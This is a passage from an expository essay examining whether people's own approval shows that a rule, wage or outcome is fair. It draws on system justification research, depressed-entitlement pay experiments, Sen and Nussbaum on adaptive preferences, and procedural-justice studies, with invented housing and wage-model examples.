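Larger tests have mostly not supported the hypothesis. *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?* (Brandt, 2013) used two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, with 151,794 respondents in all. Most average effects were either close to zero or the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, lists Brandt's paper as a failed replication of the 2003 study.

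Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, collected new data from 12,788 people in 66 samples and 30 countries. Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder, on which the top rung stood for the richest and best-educated people, with the most respected jobs. They also answered four sets of questions about legitimacy, covering society in general, trust in government, confidence in institutions such as the police and banks, and differences in status between groups. People on the top rung rated the system as more legitimate than people on the bottom rung did, by about 15 per cent of the scales' full range. The estimated relationship was positive in every country, though its size varied.

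Brandt and colleagues also examined eight conditions under which the hypothesis might hold. The 2003 paper had predicted, for example, that the effect would be more likely in countries with extensive civil liberties, because people who are free to protest but don't may feel responsible for their own position. In those countries, people with high status actually saw the system as more legitimate than people with low status did by an even wider margin. People with low status did not see the system as significantly more legitimate under any of the eight conditions.

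Most of these participants were students, none of the samples came from Africa, and probably few participants were very poor. Brandt and colleagues accept that recruiting in homeless shelters or soup kitchens might produce different results. Self-rated status is also a problem, because people who think society is unfair may rate themselves lower for that reason.

Valdes, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural test of competing hypotheses about system justification*, avoid some of these weaknesses. They used income and education as well as self-rated status, and published their analysis plan in advance. Their data covered 24,009 people in 42 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, with quotas for age and sex. People with higher incomes or more education justified the system slightly more, with a regression coefficient of 0.06 for each. Testing income and education is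 a useful check because earlier studies that supported the hypothesis had almost always relied on objective measures like these. But the participants came from a commercial survey panel that contacted people by email or through a website, so homeless people were probably scarce here too.

### Jost's reply

Jost answers that critics have tested a claim he never made. The 2003 paper itself warned that disadvantaged people are not "always (or even ordinarily)" the system's strongest supporters. But critics had some reason for their interpretation. Valdes and colleagues quote a 2004 article by Jost and others that describes the most disadvantaged people as "the most likely to support, defend, and justify existing social systems".

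Jost thinks the main thing to explain is why working-class people justify the system as much, or almost as much, as richer people do. He argues that Brandt's 2013 results are as much a problem for theories of self-interest as for his own theory, since self-interest should make poor people clearly more critical. But the 2020 and 2024 studies, published after this reply, found the pattern that self-interest would predict. So did a survey of 1,500 Americans that Jost himself cites, in which people with higher incomes justified the system somewhat more (correlations between 0.17 and 0.21).

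We can estimate how close "almost as much" is from Brandt and colleagues' figures. On average, their participants rated society's fairness at −0.64 on a scale from −3 (thoroughly unfair) to +3 (thoroughly fair), and placed themselves at about 6 on the ladder. If the overall relationship holds for this scale, people on the bottom rung would average about −1.2 and people on the top rung about −0.2. This gap is modest, which is consistent with Jost's puzzle. But the average person at either end would lean towards calling society unfair, so these data do not suggest that disadvantaged people are generally content.

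### Explanations without a separate motive

Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears accept that disadvantaged people sometimes justify the system. They deny that this requires a special motive to do so. Their rival account builds on social identity theory, which holds that people draw part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to. Caricati and Owuamalam (2020), in *System Justification Among the Disadvantaged*, summarise three of its explanations:

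- *Accuracy*: people acknowledge that another group really does have higher standing.
- *Hope*: people support the system because they expect their group to rise within it.
- *Shared identity*: people support the system out of loyalty to a larger group, such as the nation.

Caricati and Owuamalam add that people may compare themselves with others who are worse off. In one study, nurses were more likely to justify the hierarchy of health professions when they could compare themselves with healthcare assistants, who rank below them. An applicant with a minor conviction might accept the housing rule more readily if people with serious convictions fared even worse.

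Supporters of the accuracy explanation compare disadvantaged people to a football team that admits it has lost. Jost replies that a team which simply admits defeat also accepts the rules and the referee, since otherwise it would say that the other side had cheated. His point applies to the housing draw, where a survey has to be worded carefully enough to distinguish an excluded applicant's statement of fact ("people with records don't get places") from a judgement about fairness ("people with records don't deserve places").

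Jost argues against the hope explanation by citing a survey of low-income Americans. Only 24 per cent thought they might become rich one day, and they justified the system no more than the rest did. However, people can hope for a better life without expecting to become rich, and the hope explanation is largely about hope for the group. Brandt and colleagues found that low-status people who believed in social mobility saw the system as more legitimate. This supports the hope explanation, though people who already trust the system may be more inclined to believe in mobility.

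*Social identity explanations of system justification* (Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues, 2023) answers a rejoinder in which Jost and his co-authors accused Rubin's group of presupposing what they were supposed to explain. Most of the group's hypotheses apply only where people already see differences in status as stable and legitimate. Rubin and colleagues respond that both theories start from existing social arrangements, and that theirs needs only two motives while Jost's involves many more. Simplicity is an advantage, but Jost's objection still has force here, because a theory that assumes an excluded applicant considers the housing rule legitimate cannot explain why he does.

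They also disagree about whether judgements of fairness can be false. Jost thinks people can be mistaken about whether a system is just. Rubin and colleagues tie the truth of such judgements to social groups, and look to the consensus of the wider society to settle disputes between smaller groups. Their view is a problem for critics of the sufficiency claim, because if most people in a society want applicants with criminal records to come last, that society's consensus can hardly show that the rule is unfair.

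The theories differ in one prediction, about disadvantaged people who identify strongly with their group. These people should justify the system *less* if a special motive competes with group loyalty, but often more if group loyalty is the cause. Caricati, Owuamalam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Relationship Between Social Identification and System Justification* by combining 84 papers with 395,855 participants. The table shows their results for low-status groups.

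| What people identified with | Average correlation with system justification |
|---|---|
| Their nation | about 0.3 |
| Their own group, such as an ethnic group | about 0 |
| A politicised version of their group, such as feminists | about −0.3 |

The null result in the middle row supports neither side. Caricati and colleagues, who include Rubin and Spears, then divided the studies by the kind of hierarchy involved. They found a positive correlation where status differences were stable or legitimate, as their own account predicts. They made this division to try to explain the null result, so the correlation needs to be confirmed with new data. And because the table concerns differences *within* disadvantaged groups, it cannot show whether those groups justify the system more or less than advantaged ones.

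How a housing office should respond depends on why applicants approve of a harmful rule. If they approve because they feel powerless, giving them a real vote might change their answers more than a leaflet would. If they approve because they expect to get a home soon, the office could tell them their actual chances.

### The weak reading and the strong reading

The weak version of system justification theory says that *some* disadvantaged people endorse arrangements that harm them. The strong version, called the status-legitimacy hypothesis, says that disadvantaged people endorse such arrangements *more than others do*. The surveys count heavily against the strong version as a general rule, but they provide little evidence against the weak one, because many poor people can support a system even when rich people are more satisfied with it.

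We can use the housing draw to compare the two. Across both groups, the rule excludes 450 people with a criminal record and admits 1,550 people without one to the draw. The figures below are invented, and we assume that the rule is in fact unfair to the people it excludes.

| Who calls the rule fair | Excluded people mostly object | Both approve, excluded people less | Both approve, excluded people more |
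|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded people | 135 of 450 (30%) | 270 of 450 (60%) | 360 of 450 (80%) |
| People in the draw | 1,085 of 1,550 (70%) | 1,240 of 1,550 (80%) | 930 of 1,550 (60%) |
| Everyone | 1,220 of 2,000 (61%) | 1,510 of 2,000 (76%) | 1,290 of 2,000 (65%) |

The weak reading is true in every column, but the strong reading is true only in the last. In the middle column, most of the people whom the rule harms call it fair, although they are *less* favourable to it than everybody else. An office that treated their approval as proof of fairness would be mistaken. The argument of Hannan and colleagues therefore requires only the weak reading, because it does not depend on whether other people approve more.

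The same surveys give the office a reason to ask the people its rule excludes. The evidence suggests that disadvantaged people are usually somewhat more critical than others, as in the two columns before the last. If the last column were typical, polling the excluded people would be worse than polling the general public, because they would be the rule's strongest supporters. When the excluded people mostly object, 61 per cent of the general public approve the rule, while 70 per cent of the excluded people reject it. People who lose by a rule may object to it even when it is fair, but they are less likely than the general public to approve a harmful one.

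The office would also have to decide which excluded people to ask. The results of Caricati and colleagues suggest that members of a campaign for the rights of former prisoners would be more critical of the system than other people with records, and that strongly patriotic applicants would be less critical. Recruiting only through a campaign group, or only through official channels, could therefore determine the result in advance.

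It is harder to establish how often the weak reading holds. In one of the surveys behind the 2003 paper, more than 80 per cent of the poorest respondents agreed that large income differences are necessary to get people to work hard. But they may have been describing how incentives work, without approving of their own poverty. Jost also points to tests of how quickly people associate social groups with pleasant or unpleasant words, in which 40 or 50 per cent of a disadvantaged group often favour the group above them. These quick associations are not considered judgements that a rule is fair, and people could not give them as answers in a survey about housing.

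Almost all of this evidence concerns society at large. A person can believe that her country is broadly fair and still object to a rule that keeps her out of a flat, or the reverse. General questions about society also don't measure how much the system has harmed the person answering. Experiments in which women paid themselves less than men did for equal work are more relevant to the argument, because the loss can be measured in money.

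## Experiments in which women paid themselves less for equal work

The online workers who chose between imaginary housing applicants were judging strangers and had nothing to lose by their answers. Since the 1970s, psychologists have also run experiments in which people decide how much they themselves deserve to be paid, and then take the money.

### Four dollars for twenty minutes

Major, McFarlin and Gagnon (1984), in *Overworked and Underpaid*, had college students do a clerical task for 20 minutes. Each student then decided in private how much of $4 was fair pay for the work. Women took $1.95 on average and men $3.18, according to Kirkland's *Equity and Entitlement*, a 1991 article about librarians' salaries. The women paid themselves 39 per cent less. Both sexes thought they had done well, so the women were not paying themselves less because they thought their work was bad.

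When participants had information about what other people had been paid, women no longer took less than men.

The researchers then paid a new set of participants $4 in advance and asked them to do as much work as they thought fair in return. Women worked longer than men, did more work and got more of it right. Women also worked longer when they believed someone was monitoring them, while men did not, so part of the women's extra effort may have been a response to being watched. But women did more than men even when they thought nobody was watching.

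Something similar seems to happen in ordinary jobs. *Sex Differences in the Allocation of Work Effort Among Professionals and Managers* (Bielby and Bielby, 1987) describes the pair's earlier analysis of a representative sample of workers. In that analysis, women put more effort into their work than men with comparable jobs and family responsibilities. The workers reported their own effort, which is a less reliable measure than a count of finished pages.

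Jost wondered whether the gap had persisted despite the advances of feminism. In a study published in 1997, he asked 132 Yale undergraduates to write an essay about shopping for computers, and later asked how much they would pay an author who had produced the same essay. The 64 women set a price 18 per cent lower than the 68 men did, according to Stanford GSB (1998), the business school where he then taught. Judges who did not know the writers' sex found the women's and men's essays equally good. The students only named a price and took no money. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas* lists no replication of the study.

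Psychologists call this pattern the depressed-entitlement effect. It is clear evidence that people can call a payment fair when others get more for the same work. It is weaker evidence for system justification, because a woman who took $1.95 without knowing what men took had approved only an amount, not a rule that pays women less. Her approval of the amount is enough to challenge the sufficiency claim, because a developer who counts a wage as fair whenever the person who receives it says so will count $1.95 as fair too.

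### Whether the effect still appears

Later results are mixed. In *Gender Differences in Entitlement*, O'Brien, Major and Gilbert (2012) asked 53 young people on a Californian campus for the lowest hourly wage they would accept for a month of summer data entry, and found no overall difference between men and women. They then paid 79 students to spend 20 minutes circling every letter "e" in an article about obscure environmental regulations, and let them take a bonus of up to $5.

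| Averages in the circling task | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sections completed | 7.80 | 6.36 |
| Bonus taken | $2.73 | $3.79 |
| Hourly pay they said they deserved | $7.11 | $9.60 |

The women were as accurate as the men. Dividing the average bonus by the average number of sections gives about 35 cents a section for women and 60 cents for men.

Timing may be one reason the results differ. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research that found a larger gap for work people had already done than for work they had yet to do. People may accept the past more readily because they cannot change it. A company that asks applicants about future wages might therefore find a smaller gap than one that asks current staff about the past year.

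In *Depressed entitlement and the reproduction of the gender pay gap*, Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky tested couples from the German city of Mannheim in 2010, most of whom were well past student age. Participants bid the price at which they would stay ten minutes longer to sort and fold letters, and the lowest bidder got the work. Women asked for €6.02 on average and men for €7.41, a gap of 19 per cent. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the median was €5 for both sexes. A few men who asked for as much as €100 raised the men's average. Because of the auction, the bids measured what people's time was worth to them, which may differ from what they thought fair.

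More recent evidence concerns whether people ask for more money. Leonhardt (2023) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 28 per cent of American women and 32 per cent of men said they had asked for higher pay when they were last hired. Kray, Kennedy and Lee (2024) surveyed students and alumni of a leading American business school and found that women now report negotiating their salaries more often than men do. In older studies, men reported negotiating more.

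Neither result shows what people consider fair, since a woman can negotiate often and still aim for lower pay. But together with the German medians, they suggest that a company today might find a gap smaller than 18 per cent, or no gap at all.

### Why women took less

Researchers have offered several explanations. The table sets out the three most relevant to a wage survey.

| Explanation | Why a woman might take less | What should close the gap |
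|---|---|---|
| Internalised justification | She has come to believe that women's work is worth less, or that existing pay differences are deserved | Changing her view of women's abilities, or of the system |
| Comparison with the same sex | She judges her pay against other women's, which is low | Showing her what men receive |
| Realistic expectations | She knows what employers usually pay women and treats it as the going rate | Showing her that this payer treats both sexes alike |

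The 1984 experiment is evidence against a fourth possibility, that women care less about money. If that were the reason, information about other people's pay should have made little difference.

Expectations alone cannot explain that experiment either. A woman who expects a low offer from an employer has a practical reason to ask for little, because the employer can turn down a high request. But a participant in this experiment could take all $4, so her expectations matter only if she has come to think that the usual rate is fair. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that system-justifying beliefs, such as the belief that people get what they deserve, may lead people to see the usual rate as fair, but they did not test this.

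Surveys as well as experiments support the comparison explanation. Beblo and colleagues cite surveys in which women were more likely to see their own income as unjust if they lived with a male partner or worked in an occupation with many men. In a laboratory study, *Social Comparisons and Contentment*, Bylsma and Major (1994) gave students pay information about both sexes that made it clear which group was worse off. The students' sense of the pay they deserved still depended more on the pay of their own sex.

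In *The Influence of Legitimacy Appraisals on the Determinants of Entitlement Beliefs*, Bylsma, Major and Cozzarelli (1995) found that participants who thought the procedure for setting wages was unbiased judged what they deserved mainly by what their own group had earned in the past. Those who thought it was biased relied more on how well they had performed. Beliefs about legitimacy therefore seem to affect how much people rely on comparisons. This would not happen if people merely copied the nearest comparison, which suggests that internalised justification is part of the explanation.

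In *The Role of Status in Producing Depressed Entitlement in Women's and Men's Pay Allocations*, Hogue and Yoder (2003) also found that beliefs about the sexes affect how much women pay themselves. Among their 180 undergraduates, women in the control group paid themselves less than men did. When the researchers raised women's status by vouching for women's ability at the task, women paid themselves as much as men did and more than women in the control group.

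The most direct test of system-justifying beliefs produced a result that fits the theory poorly. After the circling task, O'Brien and colleagues had some students unscramble sentences such as "Rich people deserve it", to bring those beliefs to mind, while others unscrambled neutral ones. Men said they deserved $11.47 an hour after the first set and $8.61 after the neutral set. Women said $6.89 and $7.44, a difference that could easily be chance. The sentences had no significant effect on how much money either sex took. With only 51 women in the study, a small effect on them could have gone unnoticed, but the clear effect was on men, the advantaged group.

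The gap in self-pay may come partly from what men think they deserve. Pelham and Hetts (2001) found in *Underworked and overpaid* that men based their pay on their general sense of self-worth, while women based theirs on how well they thought they had done. If so, the women's figure could be more accurate, and a developer should not assume that the men's figure is the correct wage.

These explanations also overlap. In *Outgroup Favoritism and the Theory of System Justification*, Jost counts women's habit of comparing their pay with other women's, and with their own past pay, as support for his theory. If that habit is itself a form of system justification, the comparison results cannot count against the theory, but they also give little reason to prefer it to the simpler explanation that people compare themselves with whoever is nearest.

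### A model that pays people what they call fair

Suppose a company employs 100 women and 100 men who do the same job equally well. To set wages that its staff consider fair, it asks each of them in private what hourly wage would be fair for their own work. All the men say $20 and all the women say $16.40, which is 18 per cent less, as in Jost's study. The company trains a model to predict these answers from staff records, and pays each person what the model predicts.

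If the records include sex, the model predicts $20 an hour for men and $16.40 for women. The predictions are correct, and everyone receives the wage they called fair, so the model meets a participatory fairness criterion. Yet a woman who works 1,800 hours a year earns $6,480 less than a man who does the same work.

Deleting sex from the records only partly closes the pay gap. Suppose that 60 of the women and 20 of the men once worked part-time, and that this is the model's only input. The average answer is $17.30 among the 80 people with part-time experience and $18.80 among the other 120. A model that sets pay at these averages gives women $17.90 on average and men $18.50. Part-time experience is a proxy attribute for sex, and adding further proxies, such as job titles or career breaks, could bring the gap closer to 18 per cent.

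| How the company sets wages | Women's average | Men's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses sex | $16.40 | $20.00 | 18% |
| Model that uses part-time experience | $17.90 | $18.50 | 3% |
| One wage for everyone | $18.20 | $18.20 | none |

All three options cost the company the same. Equal pay does worse on the participatory criterion than the model that uses sex, because every man receives 9 per cent less than the amount he called fair. A company that chose the option that best matched its employees' answers would choose the most unequal of the three.

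The gap could also sustain itself. If the company repeats the survey a year later, women who compare their pay with their own past wages and those of other women will start from $16.40. The company may read their answers as confirmation, although its own wages helped produce them. O'Brien and colleagues describe an experiment in which people randomly assigned to a low-paid rather than a high-paid group came to see their group as less competent. Unequal wages might therefore create beliefs that later make those wages seem deserved.

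### What changes when people see other wages

The company could instead show its staff what others earn before asking what is fair. The 1984 experiment suggests that this could remove the gap in their answers.

The effect of pay information depends on which figures people see. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the gap disappears when the information leads men and women to expect the same pay. If the company published separate averages of $16.40 for women and $20 for men, Bylsma and Major's results suggest that many women would still give more weight to the lower figure. A single rate for the job would leave them no lower women's rate to compare themselves with. If the averages come from a biased procedure, telling staff so might also lead them to judge their pay by their own performance.

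The company could therefore get different judgments about whether the same wages are fair by changing what it discloses. Each woman approves of her $16.40 when asked only about her own wage, but she may well object if the company first tells her that the man at the next desk gets $20 for the same work.

A rule that counted only informed judgments would exclude the company's private survey, but the company would still have to know which facts its staff lack. Here, staff don't know that men earn more for equal work, and someone has to compare wages directly to find that out. That comparison already tests whether outcomes are fair, so the company can act on it without another survey.

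## A health survey in Bengal and the problem of adaptive preferences

The women who took less pay than men did not know what the men had taken. Noticing a fever or hunger doesn't require such a comparison, but a survey that the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made famous suggests that people's reports about their own health are no safer to rely on.

In 1944, the year after the great famine in Bengal, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed an area near Calcutta. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum reports in *Women and Human Development* that 45.6 per cent of the widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", which Amartya Sen considers the more subjective answer. The survey is probably Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). If a clinic had sent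 its doctor to everyone who reported poor health, it would have treated about 18 widowers for every widow, assuming equal numbers of each in the area.

Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation express less dissatisfaction, and that anyone who measures welfare by dissatisfaction will therefore underestimate their deprivation. Nussbaum adds that the opposite error can also occur, since men who were used to a wife's care may have felt its loss keenly and rated their health lower for that reason.

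### What the survey can and cannot show

The comparison proves little unless the widows were in fact no healthier than the widowers. Nussbaum relies on the general deprivation of Indian widows in health and nutrition, not on medical examinations of the women who answered. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, cites Indian data in which women used medical services less than men and died at higher rates at most ages, though not after 35. Many widows are older than that. He also notes that health surveys recorded more illness among women than among men. If those surveys relied on women's own answers, Indian women did not always play down their illnesses.

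Widows' poverty is also hard to measure. *Widowhood and poverty in rural India* (1997) used national data on household spending and found no evidence that widows were concentrated in poor households. This method treats everyone in a household as getting an equal share. If a family of four spends 400 rupees a month and the poverty line is 80 rupees a person, nobody in the family counts as poor, even if the grandmother gets only 50. VoxDev's *Why are older women missing in India?* describes estimates that allow for unequal sharing, in which women have higher poverty rates at all ages. Both studies use data from long after 1944, but the second makes Sen's assumption about the widows more plausible.

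Remarriage could explain part of the gap. Jensen's *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India* cites figures from 1999 showing that about 55 per cent of Indian women over 60 were widows and about 15 per cent of men were widowers, partly because men remarry more often. Suppose 100 men and 100 women lose their spouses, and 30 in each group are ill. If 50 of the healthy men remarry and none of the women do, 30 of the 50 remaining widowers are ill, or 60 per cent, compared with 30 per cent of the widows. The widowers would then report worse health even if everyone answered accurately.

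There is also no good reason to think that the famine hit men harder. One survey of people receiving food relief suggested that more men had died, but Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, points out that the respondents seem to have been disproportionately women, who have more male than female immediate relatives because they count their husbands. More complete data put the ratio of male to female deaths close to its normal level.

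Remarriage might explain why so many widowers reported poor health, but it cannot explain why so few widows did, a year after a famine. The widows may have felt well because they had stopped expecting to feel any better. They may have felt ill but not said so. Nussbaum observes that oppressed women often tell people they trust something quite different from what they say in public. Or they may have answered about their families instead of themselves. Sen reports the observation that a typical rural Indian woman might do this when asked about her own welfare. The survey is good evidence that a deprived group can report little ill health, but it cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

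### Sour grapes

Only the first of these explanations involves an adaptive preference, a preference or judgement that has shrunk to fit a person's limited options. Jon Elster modelled the idea on the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. For Elster, a preference is adaptive if someone wanted something, could not get it, and stopped wanting it without choosing to or noticing the change. A monk who trains himself to want less does not qualify, because he chose to change.

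Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning by asking whether the preference would reverse. Someone who prefers the city while living there and the country after moving there has adapted to each in turn, whereas someone who has learned from experience will usually keep the preference after the move. A further test is whether the person is free not to have what they want. If they are, necessity cannot have shaped the preference. A homeless man who says he prefers a hostel passes this test if he has turned down a flat, but not if nobody has offered him one.

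Nussbaum thinks this account covers both too much and too little. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she later gave up the idea because she could not achieve it. Her change of mind fits the fable, but nothing is wrong with it. The account also leaves out people who have never had clean water and may never have wanted it, because they have no earlier desire to lose. She met malnourished women like this in a village in Andhra Pradesh that had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water and electricity, and they would not have chosen to go back.

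Nussbaum argues that we need an account of what people are entitled to in order to distinguish the would-be opera singer from the villagers. She supplies a list of central capabilities, things that every person should be able to do or be, such as living in good health and being safe from violence. Nobody has a right to opera stardom, so giving up on it is harmless, unlike giving up on clean water.

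### Satisfaction is not a judgement

Sen also objects more generally to measuring welfare by satisfaction. He asks us to imagine someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but content with his lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen accepts that this man's happiness is worth something, but denies that it means he is doing well. Being satisfied is also different from judging that one's situation is good, because a person can consistently say that she still values something she has learned to be happy without. Asking people whether they are satisfied therefore does not reveal what they value.

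Sen proposes looking instead at what people can do and be, such as whether they are well nourished, can read, or can appear in public without shame. He also counts the options they had. A religious man who fasts and a poor woman who starves may be equally undernourished, but only the man could have eaten. Nussbaum likewise argues that the political goal should be the *ability* to live in a certain way, and that people should be free not to use it. On this approach, a city should make sure a homeless person can have a flat but should not force anyone to move into one.

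### Wanting less and approving more

Adaptive preferences mainly concern what people want for themselves, while system justification concerns what they think of the social order. The widows rated their own health and made no claim about whether widows deserved less food. In the housing draw, an applicant with a criminal record who gives up hope of a flat and comes to prefer his hostel has an adaptive preference, even if he still thinks the rule is unjust. Another who still wants a flat but believes that people like him don't deserve one is justifying the system.

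People who don't see their situation as bad often don't see it as a wrong either. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln in India where women were paid less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma did not protest, and apparently saw her situation as neither bad nor wrong. Vasanti, who spent years in an abusive marriage, always thought the abuse was painful and bad, but did not at first think of it as a violation of her rights. She wanted something better but did not yet believe she was owed it. A fairness survey that covered only whether anyone had wronged her would have missed her complaint, while a satisfaction survey would have picked it up.

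### The charge of paternalism

Critics ask what entitles a philosopher or an official to tell poor women that they do not really want what they say they want. The charge is serious because the people whose answers get discounted already have the least say. If a man is refused a flat, dismissing his opinion of the refusal adds a second loss to the first. The theory can also become impossible to refute. If complaints are treated as proof that a rule is unfair, and approval only as proof that people have adapted to it, no answer can count in the rule's favour.

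Sen's reply to the charge of paternalism does not help much with fairness. He says that rejecting someone's satisfaction as a measure of welfare is not paternalistic, because her satisfaction may differ from her own assessment of her life. Paternalism becomes an issue only when we overrule that assessment. But a judgement that a rule is fair is itself an assessment, so by Sen's account an analyst who sets it aside needs to defend doing so.

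Nussbaum answers that deferring to existing preferences is not neutral either. Laws and institutions help form preferences, so using those preferences to justify the laws is circular. She cites studies showing that people value an object more once they own it. An applicant near the front of a housing queue may likewise become attached to the rule that put him there. This is a good reason not to treat his approval as final, but it applies equally to the officials and philosophers who would overrule him.

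### Bargaining on bad terms

The philosopher Uma Narayan objects to portraying women in poor countries as dupes of patriarchy. She discusses women in a Delhi community who find the veil uncomfortable and restrictive but also value the standing it gives them and know the consequences of refusing to wear it. Narayan thinks they are making a reasonable choice under constraint, and that an outsider who treats them as deceived has misunderstood them.

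Sen's own work on households shows how this can happen. He starts from John Nash's model of bargaining, in which two people share the gains from co-operating and each has a fallback, which is what they would get if co-operation broke down. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains over these fallbacks. Suppose a husband and wife can share 100 units of income, and would have 30 and 10 units if they separated. If x is the husband's share, the solution maximises (x − 30)(90 − x), which gives him 60 and her 40. If she would have nothing after a separation, it maximises (x − 30)(100 − x), and she gets 35. She accepts less although she wants as much as before and is not mistaken about the deal.

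Sen thinks the model leaves out how people perceive their interests. Other things being equal, someone will get a worse deal if she values her own well-being less or if her contribution to the family seems smaller than it is. Adaptation can therefore make a bad bargain worse. But an outsider who sees only that the wife accepted 35 units cannot tell whether she values her own well-being too little or has no better alternative.

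Harriet Baber, another philosopher, goes further and denies that most of the alleged cases involve adaptive preferences. People with only bad options choose the least bad one, but that does not mean they like it. She also argues that a desire can be a disposition rather than a conscious feeling. Even if the women in Andhra Pradesh never thought about clean water, they may have wanted it in the sense that they would have chosen it if someone had offered it. On this view, the remedy is to give people better options, because their preferences don't need to change.

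Baber's account fits the villagers' reaction at least as well as Nussbaum's. It fits Jayamma less well, if she really saw nothing wrong with her wages. But we know Jayamma's views through an interviewer, and a worker who needs her job has reasons not to sound indignant.

### Khader's answer

Serene Khader, who works on autonomy under oppression, accepts much of this criticism but keeps the concept of adaptive preferences. She reserves it for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that the person would probably change under better conditions and after reflection. Her definition excludes people who take the least bad option while wishing for a better one. People with adaptive preferences can still exercise judgement in other parts of their lives. For example, a woman who eats too little because she thinks her husband's meals matter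 more may still run a business shrewdly.

Khader thinks that someone who suspects a preference is adaptive should talk with the person rather than overrule her. If hostel residents say dormitories are good enough for them, a housing officer who follows this approach would ask what they like about the hostel and what they would lose by moving to a flat. Some might say they would be lonely, or would lose the only doctor who knows them. The officer might then look for flats nearby, or drop the suspicion. The residents could also change the officer's idea of a good home. Khader's approach fits Sen's warning against seeing deprived women as patients rather than agents.

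Under this approach, the officer decides whose preferences look suspicious enough to discuss, and residents who depend on the office may agree with whatever the officer seems to want. The condition that a person *would* change her mind is also a prediction and may be wrong. Still, deliberation gives her a chance to correct the mistake, which she would not have if an analyst discounted her survey answer without telling her.

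### When few people complain

Sen calls it a serious error to treat a lack of protest as evidence that there is no inequality. Agencies risk this error when they use complaint rates to monitor a model. The number of complaints depends on how many people the model treats wrongly, how many of them realise it, and how many of those think it worth complaining.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
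| Applicants wrongly refused | 40 | 5 |
| Share of them who realise it | 50% | 100% |
| Share of those who complain | 20% | 80% |
| Complaints | 4 | 4 |

Office A wrongly refuses eight times as many people as Office B but receives the same number of complaints. A low complaint rate is therefore weak evidence of fair treatment where people can't see how the office treats others, have never known anything better, or fear that complaining will count against them. It is better evidence where applicants know the rules and the results, can complain safely, and do complain about other things.

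These doubts justify looking for other evidence, such as a check of refused applications, but they don't show that anyone has adapted. Poor living conditions alone don't show it either, because people can know that their conditions are bad. Before discounting a view as adaptive, an analyst needs some sign of adaptation other than the view itself, and has to rule out ignorance, fear and sensible bargaining.

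A change in people's options can provide such a sign. Suppose 100 hostel residents say in private, with full information, that they would rather stay than have a flat. The office then picks 20 of them at random and actually offers each one a flat, with no penalty for refusing. If 15 accept, the original answers were a poor guide to what the residents would choose. Elster might say that the offer revived their desire for a flat, and Baber that they had wanted one all along, but on either view the office should not cite the survey as a reason to build fewer flats. If only two accept, the office should believe what the residents said.

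Judgements of fairness are harder to test in this way, because a new option also changes people's interests. A man who gets a flat under a new rule may call the old rule unfair only because he gained from the change. A change of mind would be stronger evidence if it came from people who gained nothing, such as applicants who still have no flat but have seen another city house people with criminal records without trouble. The office should also apply the same test to people whose views it finds convenient and to those who have done well under the rule, just as the widowers' answers in Bengal may have needed as much scrutiny as the widows'.

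## Experiments in which perceived fairness moved and the treatment did not

Offering hostel residents a real flat would test whether their answers change when their options do. Psychologists have also done the reverse: they give everybody the same result, vary something else, such as whether people may speak before the decision, and then ask how fair it was. If the ratings differ, a better result cannot be the reason.

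### Being heard

The research began in the early 1970s with simulated court cases. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared adversarial trials, in which each side presents its own evidence, with inquisitorial trials, in which the person who decides the case also investigates it. The two sides don't choose the verdict in either kind of trial. *Voice Content* (Menke, 1990) describes a 1974 experiment in which the researchers controlled the verdicts. Participants rated the outcome as fairer when it came from an adversarial trial.

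Robert Folger, who studied how people react to the division of rewards, called this chance to speak "voice" in 1977. Two years later, according to Bobocel and Gosse's review *Procedural Justice*, he and three colleagues coined the term "fair process effect". This is the finding that people judge an outcome fairer when they had a say or saw a fair procedure. Researchers have found it repeatedly, even when people disliked the outcome. Van den Bos (2023) notes in *Basic Review* that laboratory studies can show that the procedure causes the effect, which is harder to show in real workplaces.

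One explanation is that people treat the procedure as evidence about the result. Folger (1987), in *Distributive and Procedural Justice in the Workplace*, argues that people judge a procedure by the results they expect it to produce on average. If so, they have some reason to think better of a decision when the people it affects could speak first, because speaking may correct a mistake. For example, a housing applicant could tell the office about an illness missing from her file.

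In 1990 Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested whether people value having a say only because it might get them a better outcome. They gave participants a goal for a piece of work. Some could comment before the researchers set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand gave the highest fairness ratings, but those who spoke afterwards still gave higher ratings than those who had no say, even though their comments came too late to improve the goal.

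Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, argue that having a say also makes people think they will get what they want. In the invented city, 200 applicants compete for 70 flats, so their average chance is 35 per cent. If every applicant talks to an officer and comes away expecting a 50 per cent chance, together they expect 100 flats. The hearings may change who gets a flat, but the city still has 30 fewer flats than the applicants expect.

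Fair procedures affect people's support most when the decision goes against them. *High procedural fairness* describes this pattern among employees and cites more than 40 other studies that found it. Menke reports that leading researchers Allan Lind and Tom Tyler call the benefit to the decision-maker a "cushion of support". An office that turns down 130 of its 200 applicants therefore has a reason to hold hearings even if it does not intend to consider what applicants say.

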